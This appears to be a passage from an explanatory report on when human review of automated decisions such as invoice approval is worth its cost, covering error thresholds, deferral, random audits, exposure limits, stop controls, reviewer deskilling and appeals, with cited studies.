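| Credit scores under EU law | One score can reach many lenders | Article 22, later also the AI Act | Little, if lenders rely strongly on the score |
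| Agents within a frame | Gaps in the frame | Depend on the decision | The goals and the limits |
| Agents that run shops | Copies of a model have the same blind spots | Employment and contract law, among others | A stop to an illegal contract and to false invoices |

Many of the most costly mistakes affected a whole policy, so a person reviewing single cases was unlikely to catch them. People were more useful when they knew something the software didn't, like the employee who had heard of the law on onion contracts. But these cases are not a random sample, so counting them can't show how often review works. An organisation has to calculate that for the decision it faces.

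### A rule for a single case

Suppose software approves suppliers' invoices and a clerk may review each one before the payment goes out. Let p be the probability that the software is wrong and L the loss from an error. The clerk corrects a wrong decision with probability d. She also overturns a right one with probability f, which causes a loss of M. Each review costs r.

| Software | Clerk | Probability | Effect of the review |
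|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Corrects it | pd | Saves L |
| Wrong | Misses it | p(1 − d) | None |
| Right | Leaves it alone | (1 − p)(1 − f) | None |
| Right | Overturns it | (1 − p)f | Costs M |

Review is therefore worthwhile if

pdL − (1 − p)fM > r

Suppose the software is wrong about 4% of invoices, and each wrong payment costs 2,000. The clerk catches half of these errors. She also blocks 3% of the good invoices, which costs 500 each time in late fees and delayed deliveries. Her time costs 12 per invoice. The two terms are:

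pdL = 0.04 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 40

(1 − p)fM = 0.96 × 0.03 × 500 = 14.40

The benefit is 25.60, so the company gains 13.60 per invoice after paying for the clerk's time. If she hurries and catches only 10% of the errors, the first term falls to 8 and the review loses 6.40 per invoice before counting the cost of her time.

Solving the inequality for p gives the error rate above which review pays:

p > (r + fM) / (dL + fM)

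The threshold is 27 / 1,015, or about 2.7%, for the careful clerk and 27 / 215, or about 12.6%, for the hurried one. A hurried review presumably costs less than 12, but if the clerk still blocks 3% of good invoices, even a free review would do more harm than good below an error rate of 7%. If she signs everything unread, d and f are both zero, so the review blocks no invoices, good or bad, and its cost is wasted.

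*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads financial documents. Its version combines d and f into one probability that the result is still wrong after review. This requires fewer estimates, but it doesn't distinguish between missing a wrong payment and blocking a good one, which usually cost different amounts.

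Improving the software can be cheaper than adding a reviewer. In a small comparison in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a weaker AI model with a review cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors got through in either case.

### How good is the reviewer?

The two clerks differ only in d, and the time available for a review probably affects d more than anything else a manager controls. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed US patent examiners through promotions that cut the hours they had for each application. An examiner must grant a patent unless she can give reasons to refuse it. As the time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Because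 the examiners were not checking software, the study is evidence about haste and does not measure automation bias.

Giving patent examiners more time can save more than it costs. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

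The chance of overturning a right decision, f, gets less attention than d. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people followed AI advice less often because they were concerned about their image, although they knew the advice was 85% accurate. When they rejected it, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians also left much good advice unused. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

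Sánchez also describes breast cancer screening as a setting where people and software work well together. In a Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

A company can't judge its reviewers by the number of errors they find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors grow with volume. If 10,000 invoices contain 400 errors, the careful clerk finds 200 and the hurried one finds 40. A manager who saw only the number of errors found might conclude that the software had improved and give the clerk even less time.

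The company could measure d by planting errors in invoices, just as an insurer could plant denials to test its doctors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends such tests and suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. To measure f, the company also needs to include invoices known to be correct in the queue. Reviewers' own assessments of their work can't replace these tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

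### Learning to defer

Reviewing everything is wasteful if the errors are concentrated in a few cases. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 90% of invoices and 31% for the other 10%, so the average is still 4%. With the careful clerk, reviewing all 1,000 invoices gains the company 13,600. Reviewing only the 100 risky ones gains about 28,800, because the other 900 reviews cost more than they save.

Research on "learning to defer" develops software that chooses which cases to hand to an expert. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the basic condition for doing so is that the expert should reduce the expected loss by more than the fee. Process researchers had already used similar calculations to decide when to intervene in a running case. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) weighed the cost of an intervention against the loss it might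 prevent. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) found that changing the alarm threshold as a case progresses can minimise the net cost. Timing also matters for a clerk, who can correct far more before a payment goes out than afterwards.

All of this depends on estimating p for each case, and current models may be bad at that. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used the confidence of GPT-5-mini and of human participants to choose between their answers. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have added almost nine points. But the model's confidence was about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones. The participants were online recruits, not specialists, and the model is well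 behind the best current ones.

A company that compares models only by accuracy can overlook how much human review each one needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

The cost of a review also depends on the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how time spent on one case delays every case behind it. If each review adds 10 in delay costs for other invoices, the full cost r is 22, and the careful clerk's threshold rises from 2.7% to 3.6%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that accounts for the queue. In tests on question-answering data, accounting for it became essential when experts couldn't keep up with the cases sent to them.

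### Random audits when the error rate is uncertain

The rule treats p as known, but a company learns whether a decision was right mainly from the cases it reviews. Saketos and colleagues warn that an early estimate that is too optimistic can go uncorrected, because the software stops sending that kind of case to experts and nobody finds the errors. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, and sends more cases to experts until there is better evidence.

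Another solution is to audit some of the unreviewed decisions at random. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine such spot checks with a confidence threshold. An expert reviews every decision below the threshold and a random share of those above it. Suppose a company accepts that 10% of errors escape review, and spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions. One error found in a spot check then represents about 20 errors among such decisions, so the threshold must rise sharply. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With a step size of 0.01, the two changes are:

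0.01 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) / 0.05 = +0.17

0.01 × (1 − 1 − 0.10) / 1 = −0.001

This keeps the share of escaped errors near the target even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more reviews. The guarantee is loose at first because, with these settings, the share can differ from the target by up to 120 / n, where n is the expected number of errors. At an error rate of 4%, 30,000 invoices contain 1,200 errors, and the guarantee is only that no more than 20% escape. In experiments with safety checks, text annotation and data labelling, the share generally stayed close to the target.

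Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right, so an audit needs more care than a routine review. If the auditor misses half of the errors and raises no false alarms, a true error rate of 4% will look like 2%. That is below the careful clerk's threshold, so the company would wrongly stop reviewing.

A record with no errors can also be misleading. Lonkar shows that if n independent audits find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. The company would need about 112 audits without an error to show that the error rate is below 2.7%, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Invoices from a single supplier tend to contain the same mistakes, so a sample with many invoices from one supplier has to be larger.

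Audits find common faults much faster than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of items would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 4% would fail, the chance drops to 50%.

Auditors should also look at cases the software does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the US food assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 24 reached it when ordinary review of unflagged cases was added. The AI could not detect some types of error, so better detection of the others could not replace ordinary review.

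### Limits and a stop control for shared errors

The rule also treats each error separately. If errors are independent, 10,000 invoices a month at an error rate of 4% produce a loss of about 800,000, and the total rarely differs from that by more than a tenth. If the software instead works perfectly in most months, but once every 25 months a fault sends every payment to the wrong account, the company loses 20 million in that month. The average monthly loss is the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer.

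Reviewing each invoice may not help in the bad month. If somebody has put false account numbers into the supplier database, a clerk who checks invoices against it will find that they match. A limit on total exposure, like the monthly cap on a buyer agent's contracts, would still work. The company could allow the software at most 1,000 payments awaiting supplier confirmation at any time, which would limit the loss from the fault to 2 million.

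Unlike a limit, a stop control depends on someone noticing a problem. If the company pays 500 invoices a day and the first complaints arrive after three days, 1,500 payments will have gone out by the time a manager stops the software. The loss will be 3 million, far less than 20 million. But when results take months, most of the damage may be done before anyone has a reason to stop the software. A company that uses an outside supplier's software may need both a limit and a stop control, because an update can change every decision overnight.

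### Reviewers who lose their skill

The value of d can also fall over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention, and those who no longer do the work forget how. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more the machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

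The clearest business example is an accounting firm described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). Its accountants relied for years on software that automated one accounting process. When the firm replaced it with a less automated program, they could no longer carry out the process. Workers and managers may not notice such a loss of skill while the software runs well.

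Results from medical studies are mixed. In one, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun using it routinely. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

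*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, not a significant change. The margin of error just excludes a relative fall as large as the earlier study's, though the two studies counted different growths. The accountants probably forgot their skills more easily because they had stopped doing the work, while these doctors still carried out the whole examination themselves with the AI on.

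At an error rate of 4%, the clerk's review costs more than it saves once she catches fewer than a third of the errors. Planting errors in her cases would show whether her catch rate had fallen that low, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the software to prevent such a decline. Random audits can provide some of that practice if the auditor decides each case before seeing the software's answer. A company that wants to be able to stop its software also needs enough people who can still do the work. Car lenders didn't have enough of them when the pandemic made their models unreliable.

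### A right of appeal for the person affected

The rule's result depends on whose losses L includes. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses a claim, and the patient loses 2,000. If only 5% of such patients appeal successfully, the insurer loses an average of 100 per wrong refusal. With the other figures unchanged, counting only the insurer's losses raises the threshold for review from 2.7% to 41.5%. An insurer using that higher threshold would almost never pay for a careful review, even though patients would gain far more than the review costs. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that an agent's action can shift costs to a weaker partner.

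An average can also hide who suffers from reviewers' mistakes. *Man and machine* cites a study of criminal sentencing in which race and employment were among the factors that predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. A company that measures f should therefore compare it across groups.

Even a cost comparison that counts everyone's losses leaves out some duties. European data protection law, for example, lets people contest many decisions made solely by software, whether or not the review saves more than it costs.

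Reviewing appeals can also be a good use of reviewers' time. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 40 of them wrongly. If 30% of those 40 appeal but only 5% of the other 960 do, the company receives 12 justified appeals and 48 unjustified ones. This means 20% of the appealed refusals are wrong, which is high enough for even the hurried clerk's review to be worth its cost.

This does not help the other 28 people who were wrongly refused. The company can use random audits to estimate how many such people there are, then reopen the refusals that resemble the errors it found. An appeal against a dismissal or a refusal of urgent medical care may come too late to repair the harm, which is a reason to require a careful human decision beforehand.
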